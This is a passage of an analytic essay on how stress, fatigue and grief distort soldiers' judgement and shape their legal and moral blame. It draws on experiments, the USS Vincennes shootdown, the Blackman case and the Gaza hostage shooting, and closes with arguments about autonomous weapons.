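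The average effect across the research is smaller. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effects of High Stress on Eyewitness Memory* (Deffenbacher, Bornstein and colleagues, 2004) combined the available experiments and found that high stress reduced correct identifications by 0.31 of a standard deviation, a modest effect. Some laboratory experiments have found no effect on identification, probably because a laboratory cannot frighten people as much as the survival school does. But the school's trainees had also gone without food and sleep, so fear may not explain the whole difference between the school and the laboratory.

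The results apply most directly to a scout who says he recognises a militant who fired on him last week. They apply less to a report that three tracked vehicles are moving south, since the scout is counting vehicles, not recalling a face. In either case the captain should not treat the scout's certainty as evidence, and should give more weight to a photograph taken at the time, even a poor one, than to a confident memory.

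### Fatigue and the ability to foresee trouble

Tired soldiers can look fit for duty because some of their skills barely decline. *The Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance During Continuous Combat Operations* (Institute of Medicine, 1994) reports that a soldier who has not slept for 90 hours can group his shots on a fixed target as tightly as a rested soldier. But if the targets pop up at random times and places, his performance falls below 10 per cent of its normal level. An officer who judged tired soldiers by their shooting at fixed targets would conclude that they were ready to fight.

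In 2005, Harris Lieberman and colleagues tested a broader range of mental abilities in 31 officers from an elite US Army unit during 53 hours of simulated combat in the heat. The officers slept for about three hours in total and lost about four kilograms each. Their reaction times, vigilance, memory and reasoning all deteriorated sharply, by more than is typical with alcohol or sedatives. The officers were experienced volunteers, so the decline is hard to attribute to poor soldiering. But they were also hot, hungry and dehydrated, and the experiment cannot separate these effects from the lack of sleep, so it is better evidence about the combined stresses of combat than about sleep loss alone.

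The usual explanation is that complex thought depends heavily on the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, which is particularly sensitive to sleep loss. People can partly compensate by slowing down. According to the National Academies chapter, sleep-deprived people usually preserve their accuracy at the expense of speed, which is why it uses throughput, or speed multiplied by accuracy, as its measure of performance. Suppose a rested analyst checks 40 images an hour with 95 per cent accuracy, and so gets 38 right. When tired, the same analyst might check 25 an hour with the same accuracy, and get about 24 right.

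Slow judgement is more dangerous under a veto than under approval, where nominations wait for a decision. In the earlier example, a supervisor with an alarm had 2 seconds to spare in the veto window. If fatigue slows the judgement by 3 seconds, a correct abort command arrives a second too late. Tired people who can't take more time may also judge less accurately. ABC News' *When Sleep Suffers, So Does Decisiveness* describes a study of 49 US military cadets, which suggested that sleep loss impairs the quick, intuitive sorting soldiers use to tell an enemy from a civilian.

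In an experiment that Rolf Larsen published in 2001, 44 Norwegian cadets who had hardly slept for several days were ordered to fire on targets that were supposed to be dummies. The cadets believed they had live ammunition, but the instructors had secretly made the weapons safe and replaced the dummies with people. Although the people moved about, 59 per cent of the cadets fired, and few of the others tried to warn their comrades.

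The cadets may not have noticed the people, may have noticed them without realising what their presence meant, or may have understood and obeyed anyway. Only the first two are obviously effects of fatigue. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many rested cadets would have fired on the same order, since rested people often obey too. The experiment is still a warning to commanders who expect exhausted soldiers to catch a mistake in their orders.

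*The impact of partial sleep deprivation on military naval officers' ability* (Olsen, Pallesen and Espevik, 2013) compared 62 first-year cadets at the Royal Norwegian Naval Academy when they were rested and after they had slept an average of two and a half hours a day for five days. Each cadet took part in one simulated combat mission in each condition. Half did the rested mission first, so practice could not explain the difference between the two conditions. After a briefing and 20 minutes of planning, each cadet had ten minutes to write down every moral and tactical problem that might arise. Three experts who did not know which cadets were tired assessed the answers.

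Rested cadets listed an average of 4.7 tactical problems, and tired ones 3.5. The number of moral problems, such as being unable to tell locals from enemies when aiming, fell from 3.0 to 2.0. Olsen and colleagues scored each problem for how likely and serious it was, and the total scores fell by about a third in both categories. The average score per problem did not fall significantly, so tired cadets listed fewer dangers but still thought of the obvious ones, perhaps because training had made them automatic.

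This finding matters most for advance planning. A tired captain would probably remember to ask about buses but might forget the tracked excavator. However, the cadets were in a simulator, and the study did not measure how well they then fought. A cadet who listed fewer problems might have handled the unlisted ones well when they came up.

### Fatigue and moral reasoning

Foreseeing a moral problem is different from reasoning well about one. In 2010 Olsen and two other colleagues tested the reasoning of 71 Norwegian cadets after the same five days of short sleep. They used the Defining Issues Test, which presents moral dilemmas and asks people to rank the considerations that matter most for a decision. It scores how much weight people give to principles such as fairness, to rules and social order, or to their own interests, rather than which decision they make. Tired cadets relied less on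 principles and more on rules. Those who scored highest for principled reasoning when rested dropped the most. Part of their drop may be statistical, because people selected for unusually high scores tend to score lower on another occasion, whether or not they have slept.

Sunde, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work*, gave a newer version of the test to 30 young adults, mostly students, at half past three in the morning on the second of three simulated night shifts. The average score for principled reasoning was 51 in the daytime and 46 at night. Reliance on rules rose from 23 to 27, while self-interest hardly changed. The researchers suggest that bluish light might protect moral reasoning, because the night-time drop was clear only under warm white light. But scores under the two kinds of light did not differ significantly, so commanders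 should not rely on changing the lighting to solve the problem. The results agree with the earlier experiment, although the effect was small and only 20 people completed all three tests.

Relying more on rules can be helpful. If the captain's order forbids a strike beside the houses, a tired operator who applies it mechanically will protect the people inside. But it is dangerous when the rule does not cover the case. If a crew climbs out of a halted carrier with raised hands, someone has to recognise that the order to destroy carriers no longer applies. Heavy fatigue is therefore a reason to write foreseeable exceptions into the orders while someone is still rested enough to think of them.

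Not every study has found that sleep loss worsens moral decisions. *The effects of 53 hours of sleep deprivation on moral judgment* (Killgore and colleagues, 2007) found that sleep-deprived people took longer over emotionally difficult dilemmas and were somewhat more willing to call a course of action appropriate. Those with high emotional intelligence changed their judgements less. Killgore warned against reading these results as a decline in morality, according to AASM's *Sleep deprivation affects moral judgment*. Sunde and colleagues also cite a study that found no such effects after one night without sleep. All these tests used hypothetical dilemmas, and a person who reasons badly about an imaginary case when short of sleep may still refuse to shoot a real prisoner.

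Evidence from actual operations is harder to interpret. *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* describes an anonymous survey of 679 American soldiers in Afghanistan, in which those who slept too little reported more accidents and mistakes. But the soldiers who slept least may also have had the most dangerous jobs, which would produce more accidents by itself. The experiments help with this problem because the researchers decided who slept. The survey article also cites a review in which 25 of 32 studies linked sleep loss to riskier decisions.

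### Shock, anger and the treatment of civilians

Shock follows sudden violence or loss. It can leave a person numb for a few minutes or angry for weeks, and the anger is probably the greater danger to civilians. In 2006 the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team IV surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. About one in ten said they had mistreated civilians, for example by needlessly kicking them or damaging their property. Fewer than half agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect.

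Troops who reported a lot of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating civilians as those who reported little. There was a similar difference between troops with heavy and light exposure to combat, and between those with and without signs of a mental health problem. Losses in a soldier's own unit were also associated with more mistreatment.

Combat and grief may well cause soldiers to abuse civilians, but the survey could not establish this because it recorded everything at about the same time. Troops in violent districts may simply have more contact with civilians. Suppose a soldier has a 1 per cent chance of mistreating someone in each search, whatever he has been through. His chance of doing so at least once is about 5 per cent over five searches and nearly 10 per cent over ten. The extra searches alone nearly double the chance, even if combat has not changed how he behaves.

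Poor leadership could produce the same pattern, since a careless platoon leader might lose more men and also ignore abuse. Abuse might also lead to casualties, if abused residents help insurgents attack the platoon responsible. Condra and colleagues found retaliation of roughly this kind for civilian casualties in Afghanistan but not in Iraq, so this explanation is less likely here. All the answers came from the soldiers themselves. A man willing to admit that he is angry may also be more willing to admit that he kicked someone, and others may have hidden both.

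Following the same soldiers over time would give better evidence. A roadside bomb often hits one vehicle in a patrol and misses the next, largely by chance. If the crews of the vehicles that were hit became rougher with civilians and the crews behind them did not, the difference would be hard to attribute to leadership or the district.

Fear and anger may affect judgement by changing how people estimate risk. In laboratory experiments published in 2001, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk, while angry people made optimistic ones and were more willing to gamble. If this carries over to combat, a frightened supervisor would overestimate the danger to the platoon, and an angry one would underestimate the chance that the next strike goes wrong. But the participants were not grieving soldiers, and they were judging risks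 to themselves, whereas a strike mainly endangers other people, about whom an angry supervisor may care less.

When a sergeant's friend has died, the captain can take the sergeant off the drone for an hour without waiting for proof, because this does little harm as long as someone else can operate it. The uncertainty matters more for bigger decisions, such as withdrawing a whole battalion that has taken heavy losses. If the real cause is a bad commander, resting his soldiers and then returning them to him will achieve little.

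### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time. One of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn had tilted the ship so steeply that loose equipment fell over. Its captain, Will Rogers, gave the order to fire because members of his crew had told him that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship.

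The ship's Aegis air-defence system had recorded its data, so investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty could compare what the instruments showed with what the crew said and believed.

| | What the ship's systems recorded | What crew members reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing steadily, to about 12,000 feet | Below 8,000 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots and increasing |
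| Identification signal | A civilian code | A military code associated with F-14s |
| Route | Inside a commercial air corridor | Not following the corridor as airliners normally did |

The mistake about the signal probably came first. An operator had set his equipment to read codes from the area around Bandar Abbas and did not change the setting as the airliner flew away, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. After he announced an F-14, others interpreted later information to fit. The ship sent repeated radio warnings, and the lack of a reply seemed to confirm that the aircraft was hostile, although the airliner's pilots may not have realised that the warnings were meant for them. One officer said that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. A sailor looked for the flight in an airline timetable and missed it, partly because it had left late.

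The crew also had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one around the American holiday on 4 July, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors after her crew did not defend her in time. Fogarty's team thought "stress, task fixation, and unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. They called the crew's behaviour "scenario fulfillment", which means fitting the evidence to what people already expect.

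This looks like the head start in the shooting experiment, but shared by a whole crew. It would explain why trained operators reported a descent while their screens showed the altitude rising. The psychologist Christopher Wickens suggested in 1992 that stress may have impaired the crew, but the National Academies describe this as a conjecture. Behavioural scientists told a congressional panel after the incident that almost nothing was known about how far stress affects such decisions.

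The equipment is a partly competing explanation, because it could have led even a calm crew to make the same mistake. The large displays did not show an aircraft's height. To work out whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read its height on a small screen, remember the number and compare it with the next one. The airliner's track number had also changed during the flight, and the computer may have given the old number to a distant aircraft that was descending. If so, anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data for that other aircraft.

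David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, followed the same aircraft and concluded that it was not a threat. He was not in a gun battle, and nobody beside him was insisting that it was an F-14. This comparison is rough and only weakly supports the account based on stress and expectation, because the aircraft seemed to be approaching a different ship and Carlson published his criticism after he knew the outcome.

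The investigators could learn from these causes without separating them. Stress probably made a confusing display more dangerous, and the display made the crew more likely to rely on what they expected. Rogers decided on the basis of what other people told him, so he could have been calm and still have given the order. Supervision criteria that check only the state of mind of the person with authority to fire are therefore not enough if the people informing that person are frightened. Whether stress excuses any of them is a separate moral question.

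### Supervisors far from the fighting

A drone operator on another continent is in no danger from the people on the screen, so remote supervision removes the direct cause of the error in the police experiment. If a man raises his hands, the operator can wait two more seconds to see what he does next without risking his own life.

Expectation can also distort the judgement of people far from the fighting. In February 2010 a Predator drone crew in Nevada spent hours following three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, near American special forces who expected an attack. Analysts in Florida watching the same video mentioned children, but the crew played this down. American helicopters then fired on the vehicles and killed up to 23 civilians. Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated, criticised the crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting. Although the crew were not under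 fire and had hours to look, they made much the same mistake as the crew of the Vincennes. The drone crew may have been afraid for the soldiers on the ground, or eager to take part in a strike.

The findings on fatigue apply best to drone crews, because a crew in Nevada can be as tired as soldiers in a trench. Wayne Chappelle, a US Air Force psychologist, and his colleagues surveyed 1,094 members of Predator and Reaper crews in a 2014 study. The crews' main complaints were too few staff, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours. Watching people die was not among the most common complaints. A night shift also resembles Sunde and colleagues' experiment much more closely than a firefight does.

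Remote supervisors also face long hours in which nothing happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving round a dial for two hours and report its rare double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half-hour. This matters for a veto, which requires somebody to notice a rare mistake at any moment of a long shift. An operator may do better than Mackworth's volunteers because a live video feed is much less dull than the dial, but the operator must still notice similar signals, such as the first bus on an empty road at three in the morning.

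An operator can go from bored to overloaded within a minute if several munitions detect targets at once. *Battlefield ethics training* cites evidence that a heavy mental load interferes with some kinds of moral judgement. An operator who easily manages four quiet feeds may be unable to judge two simultaneous dives.

Evidence on distress is mixed. In Chappelle's survey, about 11 per cent of the crew members reported high distress. Fewer than 2 per cent reported severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress, a lower share than among soldiers returning from Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2013, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. After allowing for differences such as age and time in service, they found similar rates of mental health problems in the two groups.

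These numbers support neither the popular image of drone crews as uniquely traumatised nor the image of them as people playing a video game. They may be too low, because only about half of those invited answered Chappelle's survey, and pilots have a reason to hide symptoms that could end their flying careers. More importantly, both studies measured the crews' health, not their decisions. A medically healthy operator can still make a poor judgement an hour after watching a strike kill a child. Experimenters could test this in a simulator by showing some operators disturbing footage and others neutral footage before a series of nominations, then comparing the two groups' checks.

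Suppose the captain now hands control of the munition to an operator at battalion headquarters, 15 kilometres from the road. The new operator has slept for seven hours and is in no danger. But he has watched an empty road since midnight, and for the last 20 minutes he has listened on the radio to a medic trying to save a soldier the operator trained with. The captain cannot see his face, and a duty roster would show only the seven hours of sleep. Before relying on the new operator's veto, the captain should therefore also ask him how long he has been watching and what he has been listening to.

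## What may be demanded of soldiers under extreme stress

The operator at battalion headquarters, still listening to the medic on the radio, might let the munition dive on a farm trailer carrying a family. The family would suffer the same harm whatever his state of mind, but it might greatly affect how much blame he deserves.

A permission makes an act right, while an excuse only reduces or removes a person's blame for a wrong act. Grief can at most excuse the operator, so a colleague who notices the trailer should grab the controls and stop the dive. The colleague would have no reason to do so if grief made the strike permissible. If nobody stops it, the survivors are owed an apology and compensation, even if no one goes to prison. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do, so the survivors don't have to wait for a court to find an individual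 guilty before making a claim.

### Judging a decision by what the person knew

The Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* describes the Rendulic rule as a rule against second-guessing battlefield decisions. The rule comes from a retreat in the autumn of 1944, when General Lothar Rendulic was withdrawing a German army from Finland into the Norwegian province of Finnmark and expected Soviet troops to pursue him by land and sea. His men removed the population and destroyed the housing, bridges and ports so thoroughly that the damage was still visible three years later. The pursuit was weaker than he had feared. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reproduces the reasoning of the American judges who tried him in 1948. They accepted that the destruction might well look unnecessary in retrospect, but acquitted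 him on this charge because he could honestly have thought it necessary given what he knew.

T.M.C. Asser Press (2023) describes a book whose newly discovered documents cast major doubt on whether Rendulic believed the destruction was necessary. If he did not, the judges were wrong about him, but the Rendulic rule still holds because it protects only people who really held that belief.

In the case of another defendant, Wilhelm List, the judges held that a commanding general who fails to obtain complete reports cannot use that failure as a defence. By the same reasoning, the captain could plead ignorance of a bus that nobody had reported, but not of the contents of the scout's message that the captain had left unread.

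The ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, added a standard of reasonableness in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose troops besieged Sarajevo. Its judges considered an attack disproportionate if excessive civilian casualties were foreseeable to a "reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" who used the available information sensibly. One of the attacks hit a crowd at a football match. According to the ICTY's digest of the case, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), half of the victims were soldiers, but the expected harm to civilians was still clearly excessive.

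Additional Protocol I requires "feasible" precautions but does not define the word. A 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A patrol under fire need not wait an hour for a drone. But if the soldiers can watch a doorway from behind a wall for another minute before firing, that precaution is still feasible even if they are frightened.

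### Honest mistakes and reasonable ones

Suppose the sergeant on the road near the town sees a tracked vehicle on video, honestly takes it for a troop carrier and approves the strike. The vehicle is the excavator, and the strike kills its driver. The sergeant had heard the scout report an excavator at that spot an hour earlier, and its digging arm is visible on the screen. After a night without sleep, the sergeant does not connect the report with the image.

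A court that considered only whether the belief was honest would acquit, because the sergeant did not mean to attack a civilian. *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare* cites the English case of Morgan for this approach, under which even an unreasonable mistake can prevent a conviction. A court that followed the Galić judgment might convict. The prosecution would have to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the target was a combatant, and the place, the report and the digging arm were all evidence that the vehicle was civilian. The defence could reply that the ICTY treated recklessness as sufficient for the crime but excluded mere negligence, and that forgetting a report seems more like negligence.

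The reasonable-person standard also leaves unclear whether a person's "circumstances" include the sergeant's exhaustion. They should include darkness, smoke, danger and the seconds available, which would limit anyone in the same position, but not the sergeant's own impairment. If they included impairment, an army would owe civilians less care as its soldiers became more tired, and a commander could lower the standard by depriving them of sleep. Exhaustion should be considered separately, when deciding how much to blame the sergeant.

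### What the Rome Statute allows

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets out the main grounds on which an accused person can avoid conviction. Four of them matter most for soldiers under stress.

| Ground | What it requires | Application to combat |
|---|---|---|
| Mental incapacity, article 31 | A mental disease or defect that destroys the capacity to understand or control one's conduct | A psychotic breakdown might qualify; ordinary exhaustion or anger would not |
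| Duress, article 31 | A threat of imminent death or serious injury, a necessary and reasonable response, and no intention to cause greater harm than the threatened one | An order to shoot given at gunpoint might qualify; general fear of the enemy would not |
| Mistake, article 32 | A mistake of fact that removes the state of mind the crime requires | Taking a broom for a rifle may qualify; not knowing that killing prisoners is a crime does not |
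| Superior orders, article 33 | A legal duty to obey, no knowledge that the order was unlawful, and an order that was not manifestly unlawful | An order to shell a supposed command post may qualify; an order to shoot a prisoner does not |

The word "destroys" in article 31 excludes nearly all the effects described in the previous section, which weakened judgement but did not abolish it. But the court's rules allow judges to reduce a sentence for substantially diminished mental capacity, or for duress that falls short of a full defence. Article 32 is less settled. *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare* records a dispute about whether a mistake of fact must be reasonable or merely honest.

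Duress is the most morally contested excuse. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, took part in shooting prisoners from Srebrenica in 1995 and said his superiors would have killed him if he had refused. In 1997 a narrow majority of the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges held that duress could not fully excuse a soldier who killed innocent people, although it could reduce his sentence. The Rome Statute leaves more room for the defence. A soldier in Erdemović's position could argue that the prisoners would have died anyway, so refusing would only have added one more death. Even if a court accepted this, the killings would still be murder, and the officers who ordered them would be guilty.

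### Sergeant Blackman

On 15 September 2011 a British helicopter fired 139 rounds at an insurgent in a field in Helmand, southern Afghanistan. Alexander Blackman, an acting colour sergeant in the Royal Marines, led a patrol to check the result. He found the man badly wounded but alive, and the marines took his rifle and grenade. Blackman had him moved out of view of a surveillance camera and told a marine who was dressing the wounds to stop. Once the helicopter had gone, Blackman shot the man in the chest while one of the marines filmed. "I've just broke the Geneva Convention," he told his men, and warned them to keep quiet.

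A court martial convicted Blackman of murder in 2013 without hearing any psychiatric evidence. Three psychiatrists later agreed that he had been suffering from an adjustment disorder, a recognised condition in which stressful events cause symptoms such as anxiety, low mood and a feeling of being unable to cope. Under English law, an abnormality of mental functioning can reduce murder to manslaughter if it arises from a medical condition, helps to explain the killing, and substantially impairs the person's ability to understand their conduct, form a rational judgement or exercise self-control.

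The Court Martial Appeal Court's *R v Blackman* (2017) lists 16 sources of stress. Blackman's post had 16 men, down from 25 in the previous group. They patrolled five to ten hours a day, usually in temperatures above 50°C, carrying at least 100 pounds of equipment. A bomb exploded in the area every 16 hours on average. His junior officer had died on patrol in May, and a month before the killing insurgents had thrown two grenades at him. He was short of sleep, and his father had died shortly before he deployed.

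His careful concealment was the main obstacle to his appeal, because it suggested he was thinking clearly. The judges answered that a disordered person can plan competently. In their view, the disorder had impaired his ability to judge whether to keep to the forces' standards and what the consequences of the killing would be, though he could still work out how to avoid being seen. They replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

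Opinio Juris' *Bad Criminal Law in the Alexander Blackman Case (With Addendum)* (2017) calls this judgment "profoundly unconvincing". The distinction between planning a killing and judging whether to do it is coherent, but the evidence was weaker than the agreement of three experts might suggest. They were reconstructing Blackman's state of mind years later, partly from interviews with him, and he had lied to investigators. None of the witnesses knew of another case that linked this disorder to killing an enemy. One of the psychiatrists, Neil Greenberg, testified that 20 to 25 per cent of combat troops sent to Iraq and Afghanistan had a mental health difficulty at some point, and very few of them shot prisoners. The best evidence for Blackman came from sources other than himself. He had an exemplary record, and people who served with him noticed that he had become withdrawn and irritable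 before the killing. A warrant officer who played golf with him that July described him as a "husk of his former self".

The appeal partly excused Blackman's killing of a wounded man but did not justify it. In *R v Blackman (Sentence)* (2017), the Court of Appeal wrote that he retained substantial responsibility, and it counted the wounded man's helplessness against Blackman. It made no difference that the man probably had little time to live. The court dismissed Blackman from the service and sentenced him to seven years. His earlier sentence for murder, life with a minimum of eight years, had been equivalent to a fixed term of 16 years, because prisoners on fixed terms usually serve half. RMA – The Royal Marines Charity has published a statement that still calls the killing a war crime.

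Under the Rome Statute, his disorder would probably have reduced his sentence but not prevented a conviction for a war crime, because it impaired his capacities without destroying them. The two systems treat such impairment differently, but both would have found him guilty of an unlawful killing and punished him less because of his condition.

### Three hostages with a white flag

On 15 December 2023 Yotam Haim, Samar Talalka and Alon Shamriz, three Israeli hostages who had escaped from Hamas, walked towards Israeli troops in the Shejaiya district of Gaza City. They were shirtless, and one carried a white cloth on a stick. A soldier identified them as a threat and fired, killing two. The third fled into a building.

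According to the Israeli military's *The Findings of the Investigation into the Circumstances of the Deaths* (2023), commanders then ordered their troops to hold fire. About 15 minutes later, the battalion commander heard someone shouting for help in Hebrew, repeated the order and called to the man to come out. When he did, two soldiers killed him. They had not heard the order because of the noise of a nearby tank.

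The troops had received several warnings. Five days earlier, soldiers had found a note in Hebrew asking for help, and others had heard cries of "hostages" from inside a building during a battle. The day before the shooting, a drone filmed signs reading "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages" on a building 200 metres away. Each time, soldiers suspected a trap. They had already met such deceptions, and barrels near the signs were of a kind often found at booby-trapped sites. A similar expectation misled the crew of the Vincennes, but the Israeli troops had better grounds for theirs.

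The military's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, concluded that the soldiers had acted without malice and done what they thought right, but that the shooting should not have happened. The three men were not moving threateningly and held up a white flag, so the soldiers should have confirmed who they were before firing. In the terms used above, he found the mistake honest and came close to calling it unreasonable. Earlier, WPR quoted an Israeli military official as saying that the soldier had broken the rules of engagement.

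The soldiers do not all deserve the same judgement. The first had a limited view of the man with the flag, according to the investigation, and may not have recognised the cloth. But when three shirtless people pose no immediate threat, a soldier usually has time for a second look. The two who killed the third man had a better excuse for not following the order to hold fire, since they never heard it. They may still have lacked sufficient reason to shoot someone coming out of a building. The published findings come from the army whose soldiers fired, and do not describe what those two could see.

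Fabian (2023), in *IDF didn't consider hostages could be walking around warzone*, reported that an early inquiry found the military had not considered that hostages might be walking around the area. Halevi's order that commanders make troops more aware of hostages was necessary but too narrow, because Palestinian civilians, or Hamas fighters who were clearly surrendering, would have had the same right not to be shot as the three hostages. The Jerusalem Post noted that this was the second recent case in which soldiers had mistakenly killed an Israeli with a white flag, and that there might be others in which troops interpreted the rules too aggressively. It also reported that the army had taken more than 700 Hamas members into custody, which suggests that soldiers in the same war could often hold fire long enough to accept a surrender.

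### Whether combat takes away the capacity for blame

Some philosophers would excuse even soldiers who kill deliberately. John Doris and Dominic Murphy argue in *From My Lai to Abu Ghraib* (2007) that people are morally responsible only if they have "normative competence", the ability to recognise moral considerations and act on them. Fear, exhaustion, grief and pressure from comrades can badly damage this ability in war, as can training that dehumanises the enemy. Doris and Murphy conclude that people who commit atrocities in war are typically not morally responsible for them, though they don't claim that the atrocities are justified.

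The experiments only partly support the second step of this argument. They show that stress shifts judgement, but the small drop in principled reasoning on simulated night shifts is far from a loss of moral competence. Most soldiers under severe stress also do not murder prisoners. Doris and Murphy could answer that the same conditions affect people differently, so nine marines who held back do not prove that the tenth could have. This is true, but excusing the tenth would then require evidence about that marine, not a general presumption that combat excuses atrocity.

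Matthew Talbert and Jessica Wolfendale reject the excuse more directly in *War Crimes* (2019). They argue that pressure affects soldiers through how they see themselves, their mission and the enemy, so an atrocity can express values and attitudes that are really theirs. A killer who treats his victim's life as worthless shows contempt for that person, and the victim has reason to resent it. On this view, the killer can be blameworthy even if his training led him to believe sincerely that the killing was right.

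Talbert and Wolfendale's account relies on evidence like Blackman's remarks to the dying man, including that the insurgents would have done the same to the marines. But the judges also found that he had come to hate the Taliban under the stress of the deployment. If his disorder helped to produce that hatred, the killing less clearly shows what he valued. The account is more persuasive for soldiers who take contempt for the enemy into every battle than for one whose character had changed within months.

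Their account can also excuse people. A soldier who mistakes a hostage for an attacker need not feel contempt for hostages, and two soldiers who miss an order because of the noise of a tank engine show no ill will. All of them might still be to blame if they fired quickly because they cared little who was in front of them.

Jeff McMahan's *Killing in War* (2009) is mainly about soldiers who fight for an unjust cause, but its treatment of excuses also applies here. McMahan argues that duress, ignorance and diminished responsibility usually reduce a soldier's blame without removing it. A graver wrong requires a stronger excuse, so a soldier needs a much better excuse for killing a helpless man than for breaking a radio. This view fits the evidence better than a general excuse for everyone in combat, and it allows for verdicts like Blackman's.

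Stress is a better excuse for mistakes of perception than for deliberate killing. A frightened soldier may have no way of knowing that fear has made him see a threat, so an army cannot reasonably demand that he always see correctly, but it can demand that he pause when he is behind cover and nobody is shooting. Blackman had nothing to interpret in a hurry, because the man he shot was disarmed and dying. He also knew the rule against killing such a man well enough to name the treaty he had broken. An army can fairly hold soldiers to that rule in almost any state short of a breakdown, because obeying it requires only that they not shoot.

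### Whether the blame moves up the chain of command

If stress partly excuses Blackman, the remaining blame may plausibly fall on whoever kept him at that post with too few men, but it does not have to fall on anyone. Sometimes an enemy attack exhausts a platoon that nobody could have relieved. And an officer who knowingly leaves an unstable sergeant in charge may deserve severe blame even if the sergeant has no excuse. The officer's responsibility depends on what he or she could foresee, had the power to change, and had good reason to leave as it was.

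The Blackman case supports the inference less than it appears to. Blackman believed that his superiors had neglected him, and two of the officers gave conflicting accounts of how much support he had received. The Court Martial Appeal Court did not resolve the conflict, because his mental state depended on what he believed. An internal navy review had criticised individual commanders, but the Ministry of Defence later called these criticisms unreliable because the officers had not had a proper chance to respond. According to Channel 4 News, the review also found that Blackman had let standards slip and that his poor leadership contributed to how his patrol treated the prisoner. His belief that he had been neglected could therefore reduce his own blame, but it does not establish that anyone else was to blame.

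The navy accepted some responsibility as an institution. The Ministry of Defence's *Naval Service internal review into Sgt Blackman (Marine A) case* (2015) reports that the fleet commander accepted all 17 of its recommendations. An institution can correct its training without admitting that a particular officer was at fault. This is useful for the next deployment but may leave the victim's relatives with no one to hold to account.

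Australia went further after its inquiry into alleged killings by special forces in Afghanistan. The inquiry found that commanders had not known about the alleged crimes, been recklessly indifferent to them, or failed to take reasonable steps to discover them. Australian Department of Defence (2023) records that the inquiry still held them morally responsible and accountable for what happened under their command, and recommended a review of their honours. Holding commanders responsible after clearing them of these failures makes more sense if responsibility here means answering for the unit one led, rather than guilt. A commander who accepts a medal for a unit's successes can fairly lose it because of the unit's wrongdoing.

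Commanders and governments also create many of the conditions that wear soldiers down. Whetham (2020), in *Special Operations Command*, found that repeated deployments, inadequate training and support, and poor measures of success imposed from above had contributed to a gradual erosion of standards in the Australian units. Those who set the measures and the deployment schedule were usually rested and had months to think, so it is fairer to demand foresight from them than from a sergeant at the end of a patrol, even if nobody can prove at what point the deployments became too many.

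Criminal law is poorly suited to this kind of responsibility because command responsibility, as usually understood, requires that a subordinate committed a crime. If the soldiers who shot the hostages made honest mistakes and so lacked the necessary intent, there was no war crime for which their commanders could be held responsible, however badly they passed on the warnings. The shooting could still lead to discipline, dismissal or compensation. The IDF's spokesman said in a briefing, "We are responsible for what happened" (IDF, 2023), which acknowledged the wrong to the three men without naming anyone who had committed it.

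The captain on the road near the town would bear much of the blame if the exhausted sergeant destroyed the excavator. The captain knew the sergeant was short of sleep and could have replaced the sergeant in minutes if a rested operator was available. If every other operator was wounded and the enemy column was close, the captain would be much less to blame, but might have to look at each vehicle with the sergeant before either of them approved a strike. Battalion headquarters might then have to explain why it sent the company to the road with only one fit operator. The sergeant would still be to blame for ignoring the digging arm on the screen, though less than a rested operator would be. The company's duty to the driver, who had come out to dig a ditch, would be the same in every case.

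## Whether machines should take over decisions that stress distorts

The sergeant overlooked the digging arm after a night without sleep. Software does not get tired, or angry over a friend's death. If stress causes some of the worst mistakes in war, armed forces might do better to let machines make the decisions that stress distorts. Whether they would depends partly on how often people and machines make mistakes in the same conditions, and partly on whether it matters in itself that a person decides.

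### A weapon that can afford to wait

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin gives six reasons why machines might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers. They do not need to protect themselves, they could carry better sensors than human eyes, and they have no emotions to cloud their judgement. Designers could avoid the "scenario fulfillment" that misled the crew of the Vincennes. Machines could also combine more information before firing and report abuses by the soldiers they work with.

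His first reason bears most directly on fear. A soldier who waits to see whether a man is holding a rifle may die if he is, but an army can send a robot closer and accept its loss. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let C be the harm of killing a civilian and M the harm of failing to stop an attacker. To minimise expected harm, one should fire only if the probability that the man is an attacker exceeds C / (C + M). If the attacker would kill a soldier, and the two lives count equally, the threshold is 50 per cent. If he could only destroy a robot, and its loss counts as a twentieth of a life, the threshold rises to 1 / 1.05, or about 95 per cent. The legal presumption of civilian status may require more than 50 per cent certainty from the soldier too, but fear inclines him to fire when he is less certain.

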